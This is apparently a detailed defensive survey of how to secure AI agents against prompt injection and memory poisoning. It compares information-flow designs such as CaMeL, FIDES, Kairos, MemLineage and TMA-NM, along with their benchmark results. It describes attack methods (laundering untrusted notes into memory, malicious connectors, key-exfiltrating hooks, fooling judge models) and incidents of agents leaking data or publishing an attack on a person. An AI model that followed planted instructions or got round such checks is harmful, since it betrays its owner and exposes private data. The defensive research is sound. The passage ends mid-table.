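Analysing a conventional program can show which inputs affect which outputs, but a language model may use anything in its context for any word it writes. It is therefore safest to assume that each output carries the combined label of everything the model has read. Under this assumption, everything a session writes after opening the mailbox counts as private.

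Integrity labels deal with the opposite problem, untrusted data influencing something important. Ken Biba proposed rules for them in 1977. Young explains in *Modeling Integrity* that Biba's strict policy mirrors the secrecy rules of the Bell–LaPadula model. A program may read only data at least as trusted as itself, and may write only to places no more trusted than itself. Under this policy, a session trusted to publish could never open the attacker's page, and a session that opened the page could never write to the notes that the publishing session loads. Biba's low-water mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers its trust level to that of the least trusted thing it has read.

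For an agent, the layer can work out both kinds of label from a provenance label, a record kept outside the model of where a piece of data came from. An integrity label then limits the data's authority, the permission it carries to determine a consequential action. The firm's data might look like this:

| Data | Who may see it | Authority over what the agent publishes |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's instructions | The owner | Yes |
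| A customer's email about a contract | The owner and that customer | No |
| The attacker's web page | Anyone | No |
| The owner's list of approved project facts | Anyone | Yes |

Only the approved list may both appear on the blog and determine what appears there.

Strict rules of this kind are hard to apply in practice. *Biba and BLP for Network Services* (2008) argues that a full version of Biba would not work for a typical internet service. Even a secure system needs exceptions. For example, any user may run the program for changing passwords, although it changes the password file, which must have high integrity.

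### Noninterference and its exceptions

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer stated the goal behind such labels more generally and called it noninterference. SRI, the research institute that developed the theory, says one domain does not interfere with another if none of the first domain's actions can influence what the second later sees. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on their paper, tests this by deleting all of one group's commands and checking whether the other group's outputs stay the same.

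For an agent, let $x$ be the trusted inputs, $u$ the untrusted ones and $A$ the protected actions, including their arguments. Noninterference then requires

$$A(x, u) = A(x, u') \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } u'$$

The layer should guarantee that the agent sends the same messages to the same people whatever text the attacker's page contains. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the probability of sending each message to each person must stay the same. A log of one run can't establish this, because the guarantee also covers what the agent would have done if the page had been different.

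Strict noninterference would prevent a lot of useful work, because no untrusted input could change a protected action. The agent couldn't move a meeting to Thursday at a customer's request, or book the cheapest flight based on prices from a web page. The equivalent rule for secrets would stop the firm from announcing how many projects it finished this year, because the total depends on private records.

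Two kinds of exception make the rule usable. Endorsement is a trusted party's deliberate decision to treat a particular untrusted value as trusted, and declassification is a deliberate decision to release particular private data. Both should be narrow. For the meeting, the layer could restrict what it accepts from the customer's email to one of 40 hourly slots and use that slot only as the new time. A hostile sender could then choose among 40 outcomes, or $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits of influence, but couldn't add a guest or attach a file.

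The model must not grant these exceptions itself, because the attacker's text may be what persuaded it. Rewording a text does not endorse it either. Laundering means transforming untrusted data so that it appears to come from a trusted origin. The firm's agent laundered a stranger's remark by turning it into its own note, which then led the agent to release private data. A decision to declassify therefore needs the same protection from untrusted text as any other consequential action.

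### Nine guarantees

These principles, together with the attacks on real agents, suggest nine guarantees:

| Guarantee | What the layer does | Attack or failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Checks every read, memory operation and action, whichever tool or script makes it | An agent that can't email a secret puts it in a web request |
| Unforgeable origin labels | Records where data came from and carries the record into notes and summaries | An impostor copies the display name of Ash's owner |
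| Integrity of action arguments | Stops untrusted data from choosing a recipient, file or payment without endorsement | An email gives a false new address for a colleague |
| Confidentiality of outputs | Compares the labels on outgoing data with the destination | Jarvis forwards an email containing a Social Security number |
| Approval bound to the exact action | Runs only what the person approved, and only once | Someone swaps a file after the check |
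| No growth of authority over time | Stops stored data from gaining permissions it never had | A stranger's remark becomes a standing convention |
| Refusal when a check fails | Treats an error or a missing label as a no | An attacker makes the checker crash |
| Tamper-evident log | Makes any change to past records detectable | Nobody can tell who wrote MJ Rathbun's combative instructions |
| Recovery | Removes a poisoned memory and everything derived from it | An agent returns to a planted preference after its user corrects it |

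The layer can bind an approval to an action by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the tool call and content it shows the person. It then runs the action only if the fingerprint still matches. This closes a gap that Siu and colleagues describe, in which an agent checks who owns a file and someone replaces the file before the agent uses it. The fingerprint has to cover the content itself, not just a link to it, because a linked document can change later, as Ash's "constitution" did.

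The rule on authority matters most for memory. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, propose that a record's authority may narrow over time but must never silently widen. They propose the same for its scope, meaning the users, tasks and tools it applies to. If a new note $d$ draws on sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$, its authority without an endorsement should satisfy

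$$\text{authority}(d) \le \min_i \, \text{authority}(s_i)$$

A summary of a web page therefore has no more authority than the page. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a malicious document gets an agent to save a note that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. A layer that follows this rule would ignore the note and check Alice's rights in the actual permissions list.

If the layer refuses an action whenever a check fails, anything that crashes the checker also blocks the action, so an attacker can crash it to stop the agent from working. This does little harm when the agent writes a weekly blog post, but the owner of an agent that keeps a server running may need a fallback, such as a person on call.

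A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its entries. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, but an attacker who controls the whole log could recompute them all. The layer should therefore regularly copy the latest fingerprint to another system. Lotfi and colleagues argue that agents could become easier to audit than the human processes they replace, because agents can produce structured records of everything they do. They also warn about cost and privacy. A log that contains the full text of every email is a target for theft.

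Recovery depends on those records. According to Ding and colleagues, a deletion has to reach summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and anything else made from the deleted entry. Each action should also be linked to the entries that justified it, so that the owner can find what a bad memory caused. Of the 435 works they surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with rolling back its effects. Recovery can conflict with logging, because a permanent log may preserve the poisoned text or private data that the owner wants to delete. Logging only a fingerprint of such text can avoid this.

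### How three other proposals differ

Three proposals from 2026 also try to define security for agents. They disagree about what to judge and how far to trust the tools:

| | Siu and colleagues | Qu and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Formal framework for agent security | Intent-to-execution integrity | Trajectory assurance |
| What they judge | Each action in its context | Every stage from the user's request to the tool's effects | The whole sequence of actions |
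| Standard | The user's task and the permitted data flows | The user's intent | Written policies, regulations and technical standards |
| Harmful tools | A kind of departure from the task | A separate problem with its own requirement | A supply-chain problem that needs continuous checks |
| Claim to completeness | None | Four properties are enough together | None |

The formal framework and intent-to-execution integrity differ on when outside text may direct an action. In simplified form, the condition proposed by Siu and colleagues is

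$$\text{secure} \iff T \land A \land (S \lor A) \land F$$

$T$ means that the user's goal is allowed and the agent is still pursuing it. $A$ means that the current action serves that goal, $S$ means that every instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source, and $F$ means that the data flows are permitted. The part in brackets is meant to let a cooking agent use the temperature given in a recipe from a website. But that part is true whenever $A$ is, and the formula already requires $A$, so $S$ never affects the result.

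Siu and colleagues give an example in which a recipe page tells the agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, but their formula would accept it. Integrity of action arguments gives the intended answer because it treats each argument separately, so the recipe may supply the ingredients but only the user may choose the card. Qu and colleagues get a similar result by requiring every action to trace back to an authenticated user, who may delegate limited authority to outside content.

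Siu and colleagues describe a shopping tool that sends an order to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. They expect a check on the agent's trajectory to catch this. But if the confirmation looks genuine, the trajectory contains no sign of the fraud. Qu and colleagues object that the framework assumes that tools are trustworthy, and they require each tool to perform only its declared functions. They cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace.

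The nine guarantees are also weak against a connector that becomes malicious in a later release. Lotfi and colleagues describe an email connector, postmark-mcp, that behaved correctly for fifteen releases before a new line of code copied every outgoing email to an attacker. A layer that checks only the agent's request to the connector would miss this. The layer would also have to check what the connector sends, and even that fails if the copying happens on the provider's own servers.

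Qu and colleagues argue that their four properties are sufficient because at each step an agent reasons, prepares an action or executes it, and the properties cover every way an attacker could corrupt those operations. Siu and colleagues found that the attacks in 87 papers all violated at least one of their own four properties, but they don't rule out attacks that would require a fifth.

Harmful sequences of permitted actions, like the hospital discharges, also test these claims. Lotfi and colleagues give a second example, in which an agent managing a 5G network moves capacity away from emergency services in small steps until the network misses its required recovery time. This doesn't refute Qu and colleagues' argument, because no attacker is involved, but the network still fails to meet its requirements. Siu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, in which an agent copies a sensitive file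 into a code repository and later makes the repository public. The nine guarantees would miss such sequences unless the layer's rules could account for earlier actions. Lotfi and colleagues' paper is a research agenda and offers no mechanism for this.

Qu and colleagues also require sound judgement, meaning that irrelevant text must not change the agent's decision. None of the eleven defences they reviewed guarantees this, and none covers all four properties. They scored the defences by analysing the designs, not by testing them. CaMeL, which takes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, got full marks for controlling instructions and data flow. But they note that such designs, including FIDES, struggle when the right action depends on what the agent reads.

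Siu et al. and Qu et al. define when an execution is secure, so their definition doesn't cover what happens after a failure. It includes neither a log nor recovery, and an owner whose agent has been storing notes for months needs both.

### The blog post

With such a layer at the software firm, the layer labels the attacker's page as outside text, and the note the agent saves from it keeps that label. On Friday, the model still follows the note and looks up the customer in the mailbox, so the draft carries the label of the customer's private data. The blog accepts only public data, so the layer refuses to publish the post.

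The same rule would also block an innocent post, because any draft the agent writes after reading the mailbox counts as private, even if it doesn't mention a customer. The owner could read the draft and declassify it. The layer would show her the exact text and destination, and warn her that the draft draws on private mail and a note from an outside page. If the agent changed a word after she approved the post, she would have to approve it again. This would stop the agent from publishing a different draft from the one she approved, but she could still approve a bad draft in a hurry.

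Replacing the mailbox with the owner's list of approved project facts would be simpler but would leave the attacker's note in the context. Under the low-water mark policy, loading that note would make the whole session untrusted and unable to publish. The owner could leave outside notes out of the Friday session. Or she could have ordinary code fill a fixed template from her list, so that the model writes nothing, which would make the posts safe but dull.

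If she later learns that the page was hostile, she can use the log to find which note came from it and which sessions loaded that note. She can then delete the note and any summaries and drafts based on it, and take down the affected posts.

### What the layer cannot promise

A label that shows where a statement came from doesn't show whether it is true. The owner's approved list may contain a mistake, which the agent would publish with full authority. The model can also invent something without an attacker's help. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's work, notes that integrity differs from secrecy because a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce bad data without reading bad data. Integrity therefore always requires some trust in the program itself.

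The layer can't supply good judgement either. Rules on private data and trusted recipients would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, because the post contained no secrets and appeared on a blog the agent was allowed to use.

A malicious owner is a harder problem, because the owner writes the rules and grants the exceptions. Even a layer that worked perfectly would publish whatever such an owner approved. The log might help establish responsibility afterwards, if the owner couldn't delete it. To prevent a harmful post, someone else, such as the company that hosts the blog, would have to enforce a rule that the owner can't change.

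## How can such a layer control what happens within one session?

To enforce rules about who may influence an action, a layer must be able to determine which text influenced that action. Because anything a language model reads can influence what it does next, the main designs either keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions or record when that model has read any.

### A planner that never reads the mail

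Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an agent into two models and a controller. The planner is a model that takes the user's request and can call tools. The reader is a model that processes untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and stores their results in variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the agent works like this:

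1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller passes the email's text to the reader.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that it is ready.
4. The planner tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The planner receives the names of the variables but not their contents, so nothing in the email can make it call another tool. The reader may follow an instruction in the email, but the worst it can do is write a bad or misleading summary. Willison lets the planner receive the reader's output in one case, when the reader picks an answer from a fixed set of categories and the controller checks it before passing it on.

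Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The solution also protects the choice of actions but not the values passed to them. Suppose the planner has the reader find Bob's email address in some meeting notes and then sends a document to that address. An attacker who has tampered with the notes can make the reader return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker even though the planned steps haven't changed.

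### One request through CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planner turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. It checks these tags against a security policy before it runs a tool.

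Suppose the head of the software firm tells her agent to "reply to the last email with the address it asks for". The planner has seen only that sentence. Its program, adapted here from a similar example of Willison's, might be:

```
email   = get_last_email()
name    = ask_reader("Whose address does this email ask for?", email)
address = look_up_address(name)
send_email(recipient=email.sender, body=address)
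```

| Step | What an attacker who wrote the email can influence | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner writes the program | Nothing | Fixes which tools run, and in what order |
| `get_last_email` | The email's text and sender | Tags the email as untrusted |
| `ask_reader` | The name that the reader returns | Tags the name as derived from the email |
| `look_up_address` | Whose address the program fetches | Tags the address as private |
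| `send_email` | The recipient and the choice of address | Checks the tags before sending |

The interpreter checks the call just before `send_email` runs. In Willison's version, the agent may send the email only if the recipient is trusted. Here the recipient came from the email itself, so the interpreter checks whether the recipient is one of the owner's known contacts and asks her if not. The policy could also require that the recipient be allowed to read the address. The attacker can't make the agent forward the whole mailbox, because no line of the program does that.

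An attacker who has taken over a known customer's account would pass the recipient check and could then get any address that the policy lets that customer read. So the owner has to write and maintain good policies, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. Small mistakes matter, as in a different checker that *The Same Zero* (2026) describes. It looked for fields with names such as `recipient` and `to`, but the email tool in the paper's test used `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`.

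### Labels instead of a fixed program

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before it has seen any results. FIDES, a Microsoft system, lets the planner choose one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the planner's context a label for secrecy and trust, which normally starts as public and trusted. When a tool returns a value $v$, FIDES applies this rule:

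$$\text{show } v \text{ to the planner if } L(v) \sqsubseteq L(\text{context}), \text{ otherwise hide it in a variable}$$

The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means that the label on the left is no more restrictive than the one on the right. The planner might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its text. It can pass the variable to a tool without opening it, or have an isolated reader process it. It can also open the variable, but that makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy may then block later actions.

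The policy can set different rules for each part of an action. For example, it might let only trusted text determine the choice of the email tool and the recipient, but allow untrusted text in the body of the message.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. For example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The reader can answer only yes or no when asked whether there is a request. A policy may allow that answer because it gives the attacker just one bit of influence over the plan. The reader then puts the meeting details in another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without seeing its contents. An attacker could still create a false appointment but couldn't make the agent send an email.

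FIDES controls where data goes but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Strict noninterference would also prevent such inferences, but Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive.

### How they did on AgentDojo

Most of these designs have been tested on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack applications. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each putting an attacker's instruction into something the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

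Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and checked by hand which attacks had succeeded. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded, and against FIDES none did. When they turned off FIDES's policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables was not enough on its own. Averaged over the four applications, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. An ordinary agent with the same checks completed only about 42%, so hiding untrusted text recovered some of the loss. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

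The perfect security score depends on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real owner doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text.

CaMeL also stops nearly every attack, but later tests found a major drawback. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) ran it on AgentDojo in October. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three of AgentDojo's four applications and had a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds based on its results.

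| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 38.0% | 82.7% |
| Hempel and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.4% | 40.4% | 87.0% |
| Ma and colleagues (AutoDojo), June 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 26.3% | 66.7% |
| Ma and colleagues (AutoDojo), June 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | 1.8% | 52.6% | 77.2% |
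| Ma and colleagues (AutoDojo), June 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5% | 40.4% | 70.2% |

Rewriting the attacks hardly helped against CaMeL, but it raised their success rate against the PIGuard filter from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL doesn't need to recognise an attack, so better wording gives the attacker little advantage.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) attributes much of the lost utility to the policy checks, reporting that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with the checks on because its rules made many of them impossible. CaMeL is supposed to ask the owner about doubtful actions, but nobody was available to approve them in the tests by Hempel and colleagues, so their figures may understate how useful CaMeL is with an attentive owner. The figures are a fairer guide to an agent that works alone, like the one that publishes the software firm's Friday post.

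### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

AgentDojo is also an easy test for a system that plans everything in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They therefore wrote 60 tasks about shopping, GitHub and daily life that all require such changes. In each task, the agent also has to follow a helpful instruction from outside text, such as a checkout page that tells it to log in first.

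CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 60% and Llama 3.3 70B 10%. None of the 560 attack cases succeeded against CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of security, since an agent that makes no progress on its task may never reach the attacker's text.

Li and colleagues made the test harder for CaMeL by telling the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, which CaMeL relies on. But they attribute the zero to the fixed program, and a confirmation wouldn't add a missing step to it. A program can include branches for foreseeable results, but not for an instruction that is unknown until the agent opens the page.

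This problem goes beyond CaMeL. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the agent is supposed to follow the list, so anyone who can edit the list can control the agent. In Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo tests, attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini succeeded 79% of the time on such open-ended tasks and 32% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details.

One response is to accept limits on what agents can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction is workable for an agent that only publishes a weekly post, but not for a general assistant.

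### Attempts to recover flexibility

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the main agent plan as it goes but keeps raw tool results out of its context. The main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the result in its own context and returns only the values that the main agent requested, in a fixed format that ordinary code checks. A validator reviews any request by the worker to call further tools.

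Part of the benefit comes from removing attacks that would otherwise stay in the context, where early text can influence every later decision. In tasks with four tool calls and no defence, an injection succeeded 61% of the time when it was in the first result and 15% when it was in the second. On AgentDojo, AgentSys reduced attack success to 0.78%, while isolation alone reduced it to 2.19%. AgentSys completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% completed without a defence.

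Even with a fixed format, the worker can return the attacker's email address when the main agent requests one. CaMeL fixed this flaw in Willison's design. AgentDyn tested ten defences but not AgentSys, although the two papers share several authors. AgentSys's good result on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on harder tasks.

Agent-Sentry learns what an agent normally does and looks for departures from it. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, pass each proposed action through up to three checks:

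1. A classifier compares the sequence of tool calls, and the origins of their arguments, with earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous actions, a program checks whether sensitive values, such as a recipient, are on an approved list and came from a trusted source.
3. A language model compares anything still undecided with the user's request.

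On AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. The second figure can include runs that passed every check but failed at their task, so it doesn't measure utility in the usual sense. Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report where each argument came from, and Sequeira and colleagues say they do not fully trust those reports. CaMeL's interpreter tracks this information itself.

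ROPE, another 2026 design, accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user, but doesn't fix the plan in advance. Ma and colleagues, some of whom also built ROPE, tested it on AgentDyn. With ROPE, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion dropped more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Still, these results suggest that checking sensitive values can reduce task completion much less than fixing the whole plan does.

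### Containment underneath

Most of these designs check tool calls, so they can't see what happens inside a script that the agent writes and runs. Owners therefore also need containment, which limits what any program on the agent's machine can reach:

| Measure | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | The agent runs in a sandbox or virtual machine | Reading the owner's other files, or altering the layer itself | Misuse of anything inside the sandbox |
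| Network limits | All traffic goes through a proxy with a list of allowed destinations | Sending data straight to the attacker's server | Sending data through an allowed service |
| Credentials held outside | The proxy adds the password or access token to approved requests | Theft of the token, since the agent never has it | Harmful requests that the proxy approves |

Limiting which sites an agent can contact doesn't fully prevent data theft, because an attacker can use an allowed site too. If the owner and the attacker both have accounts on the same file-sharing site, a proxy that checks only the site's name will allow uploads to either account. Willison therefore advises letting an agent with private data contact only services that won't expose that data to third parties. He would also restrict the links and images in the agent's replies, because the user's browser can send the data when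 it opens them.

Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues, runs the agent in a small virtual machine. All the agent's network traffic and every change to files in the project folder pass through a monitor. The monitor decrypts the traffic so it can check each request's contents as well as its destination. It treats tool calls and scripts the agent writes itself the same way. The agent's own credentials stay inside the virtual machine, so Kairos doesn't replace a proxy that holds them.

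Kairos can also postpone a decision. In one example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate guides do the same. The monitor puts the hook in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent carry on. When the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the request and a language model acting as judge discards the hook. Postponing works for changes the monitor can hold back, but if the agent needs a web page to continue, the judge has to decide on that request immediately.

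On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, about as many as without protection. When the monitor refused everything its written policy couldn't approve, task completion fell to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 51.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defence. But during attacks, the protected agent completed only 37.1% of the user's tasks, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent, because later steps often needed something the monitor was holding back.

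The judge is also the weak point, because it has to read the attacker's text when deciding whether to approve actions the policy leaves open. It can't overrule the policy's refusals. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 8.8% of the time. They succeeded on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The benchmarks only simulate tools, so Hempel and colleagues tested these rules through an adapter, and the scores don't measure how well Kairos would interpret raw file changes and network requests.

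### The notes loaded at the start

These designs generally assume that the agent's stored memory was clean when the session began. The planners in Willison's design and CaMeL are safe because they see only trusted input. FIDES labels the system prompt as trusted by default, although it allows other labels, and Sequeira and colleagues assume that the system prompt is trustworthy. Hermes, however, puts saved notes in the system prompt. In AgentSys, "memory" means the context of the current task, not notes from earlier tasks.

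Kairos is a partial exception. Any file the agent writes in its monitored folder inherits the labels of everything the agent had read by then, and keeps them in later sessions. But the monitor doesn't cover files elsewhere in the virtual machine, so the protection depends on where the agent keeps its notes.

The usual benchmarks don't reveal this gap. In *PerMIT*, a paper on securing memory, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that general agent-security benchmarks concentrate on attacks within a single task. A defence can therefore score perfectly on AgentDojo without being tested against a note that an attacker planted weeks earlier.

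Suppose the software firm runs its Friday job on CaMeL and loads the agent's notes along with the owner's instruction. The planner reads the attacker's remark about blog style before it writes the program. Following that remark, the program looks up a customer in the mailbox and puts the contract terms in the post. The check before publishing can still stop this, because data from the mailbox is tagged private. But if an earlier session had copied the terms into the notes and the tag had been lost, the interpreter would not block the post.

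## How can stored text be kept from gaining authority it never had?

An agent can easily lose a tag like CaMeL's when it saves text to memory. It usually rewrites the text first, and an ordinary memory store keeps the new wording without recording where the original came from.

This kind of laundering defeats the rule that a note may have no more authority than its sources, because the layer can no longer identify those sources. According to *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), the part of a text that triggers an action can survive after the hostile wording and the link to its source have disappeared. The paper's defence, PPMF, has the platform record each memory's source, trust level and history of changes, and checks that record before a risky action.

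### Three ways to launder a text

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three channels through which an attacker's text can lose its origin. The agent's own summary is the one that caught the software firm:

| Step | What happens | What a check at that point can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the attacker's page | Text from an unknown website |
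| 2 | It saves the remark about blog style in its own words | A note that the agent wrote |
| 3 | Three weeks later, the program loads the notes | One house rule among several |
| 4 | The model looks up a customer and drafts the post | An agent following its own conventions |

Only at step 1 is the stranger's involvement visible. A digital signature on the note wouldn't help, because the agent really did write it.

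A trusted tool can also repeat an attacker's text. For example, the firm's document converter might turn a stranger's PDF into plain text. If the layer labels results by the tool that returned them, it treats the stranger's words as coming from the trusted converter.

In the third channel, several planted items seem to confirm one another. An attacker might put the same false bank details in a web page, a forum reply and an email. A memory system that trusts a claim more when several entries support it would count these as three sources, though one person wrote them all.

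### MemLineage: recording what each note came from

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, keep a family tree of memories. Whenever the agent writes an entry $c$, the system links it to each earlier entry $p$ that was in the model's context, and gives the link a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for how much $p$ influenced $c$. Each entry also has a distrust level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside text. A new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose links are stronger than a threshold $\tau$:

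$$\text{distrust}(c) = \max_{p \,:\, w(p,c) > \tau} \text{distrust}(p)$$

So if a chain starts from outside text and every link in it is strong, the last entry is also untrusted, however many sessions lie in between. The agent may still read that entry, but the system refuses sensitive actions that depend on it.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the weights. In one scripted test, the first link had a weight of 0.9, and each further rewriting reduced the weight by 30%. The fifth link had a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch the first four rewritings and miss the fifth. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.1 or lower for chains of that length.

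If none of an entry's links to its parents is strong enough, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. One of its methods for weighting links uses a second language model to score how much each parent mattered, and that model has to read the attacker's text. An attacker who gets the model to score every parent low can therefore make the entry count as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this risk. They make the model harder to manipulate and note that an owner can switch the default to untrusted, though this causes more false alarms.

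A cruder setting gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, so an attacker has no judge to fool. With that setting, MemLineage stopped all three attacks in the paper's scripted tests, which used fixed sequences and no live model. Signatures alone stopped one. In a small live test of a two-session attack, GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

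Even the crude setting may lose links. By default, the software takes a new note's parents from the most recent retrieval. If the agent opens the attacker's page, searches for something else and only then writes its note, the page may not be among the parents.

### TMA-NM: authority fixed when the text arrives

Louck argues that a defence shouldn't decide from anything an attacker can change, which rules out both a memory's wording and a link that rewriting can break. His design, TMA-NM, gives every item an origin when the agent stores it. A monitor outside the model determines the origin from the channel the item came through, never from what it contains:

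| Origin | What the item may do |
|---|---|
| The user, or a tool on an approved list | Determine a consequential action |
| The agent's own notes | Inform the agent |
| Anything else | Nothing consequential |

Text derived from an untrusted source is also untrusted. A note based on a web page stays untrusted however the agent words it. A tool's output is untrusted if any input to the call was, so text converted from a stranger's PDF is as untrusted as the PDF.

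Untrusted information can still lead to action if somebody suitable vouches for it. When the agent proposes a payment, a message or a change of settings, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the value that matters for security, such as the payee or the recipient.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that put this value forward. If there are none, it allows the action.
3. It counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, it allows the action.
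4. It checks whether the user has freshly approved this exact action. If so, it uses up the approval and allows the action.
5. Otherwise it refuses.

Two sources count as independent only if different organisations or departments run them and they don't draw on the same data. The firm's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would qualify, but three planted pages would not, because none of them is trusted. The user's approval covers one tool, value and amount, and can be used only once. It is void if the agent changes the payee after the user has agreed.

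In Louck's example, a web page plants an instruction in an agent's memory to send the customer list to a certain address whenever somebody mentions backups. The monitor blocks the agent from sending the list because the address comes from an untrusted memory and nobody has confirmed it.

The software firm's Friday post is a harder case because the destination is the owner's own blog, which no attacker suggested. If the owner has listed only destinations as values that matter, step 2 finds nothing untrusted and the contract goes online. She could also list the post's text, but the monitor would then have to work out whether the attacker's note had shaped it. Information-flow control would catch this leak more directly, through the secrecy labels it puts on the mailbox.

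#### What the theorems cover

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's authority by laundering it. In symbols, a defence $D$ is malleable if some item $x$ and some series of laundering steps $\tau$ satisfy

$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsupset D(x)$$

where $\sqsupset$ means "has more authority than". The security goal is that no item of untrusted origin authorises a consequential action without two independent trusted confirmations or a fresh approval of that action. Louck states three theorems about it:

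- **T1:** A defence that decides from content, or from links derived from content, is malleable and can violate the goal.
- **T2:** Without labels fixed at the time of writing, the goal can fail.
- **T3:** Labels fixed by origin, with authority raised only by two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval, are enough to meet the goal.

All three are about a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. A program called a model checker went through every state the model can reach. For T1 it found a violation in three moves: store untrusted text, paraphrase it and act on it. For T3 it found none in 3,270 reachable states.

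To extend T3 to larger systems, Louck had the checker start from every state that satisfies a condition, including states the system could never reach, and confirm that each possible step preserves that condition. He then argued by hand that the reasoning doesn't depend on the number of memories or sessions. A complete machine-checked proof for systems of any size is still missing.

T1 is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only defences that rely entirely on an item's wording and its links. In the model, paraphrasing alters both, so these defences are bound to fail. T1 does not cover a link that the surrounding program records and no paraphrase can remove. Louck accepts this and says that a system with such links would count as a version of his own.

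TMA-NM needs such records too, because the monitor can't mark a note as untrusted without knowing what the note came from. Louck says that doing this for a real agent requires tracking individual values through the model's work, which he leaves to future research. One of his supporting studies matched text instead, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The safe fallback is to distrust everything the agent writes after it reads a stranger's page.

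#### The benchmark

Louck compared five kinds of defence on eight models. The figures are the percentage of runs in which the attacker's action went through:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Judging content | 0 | 68 |
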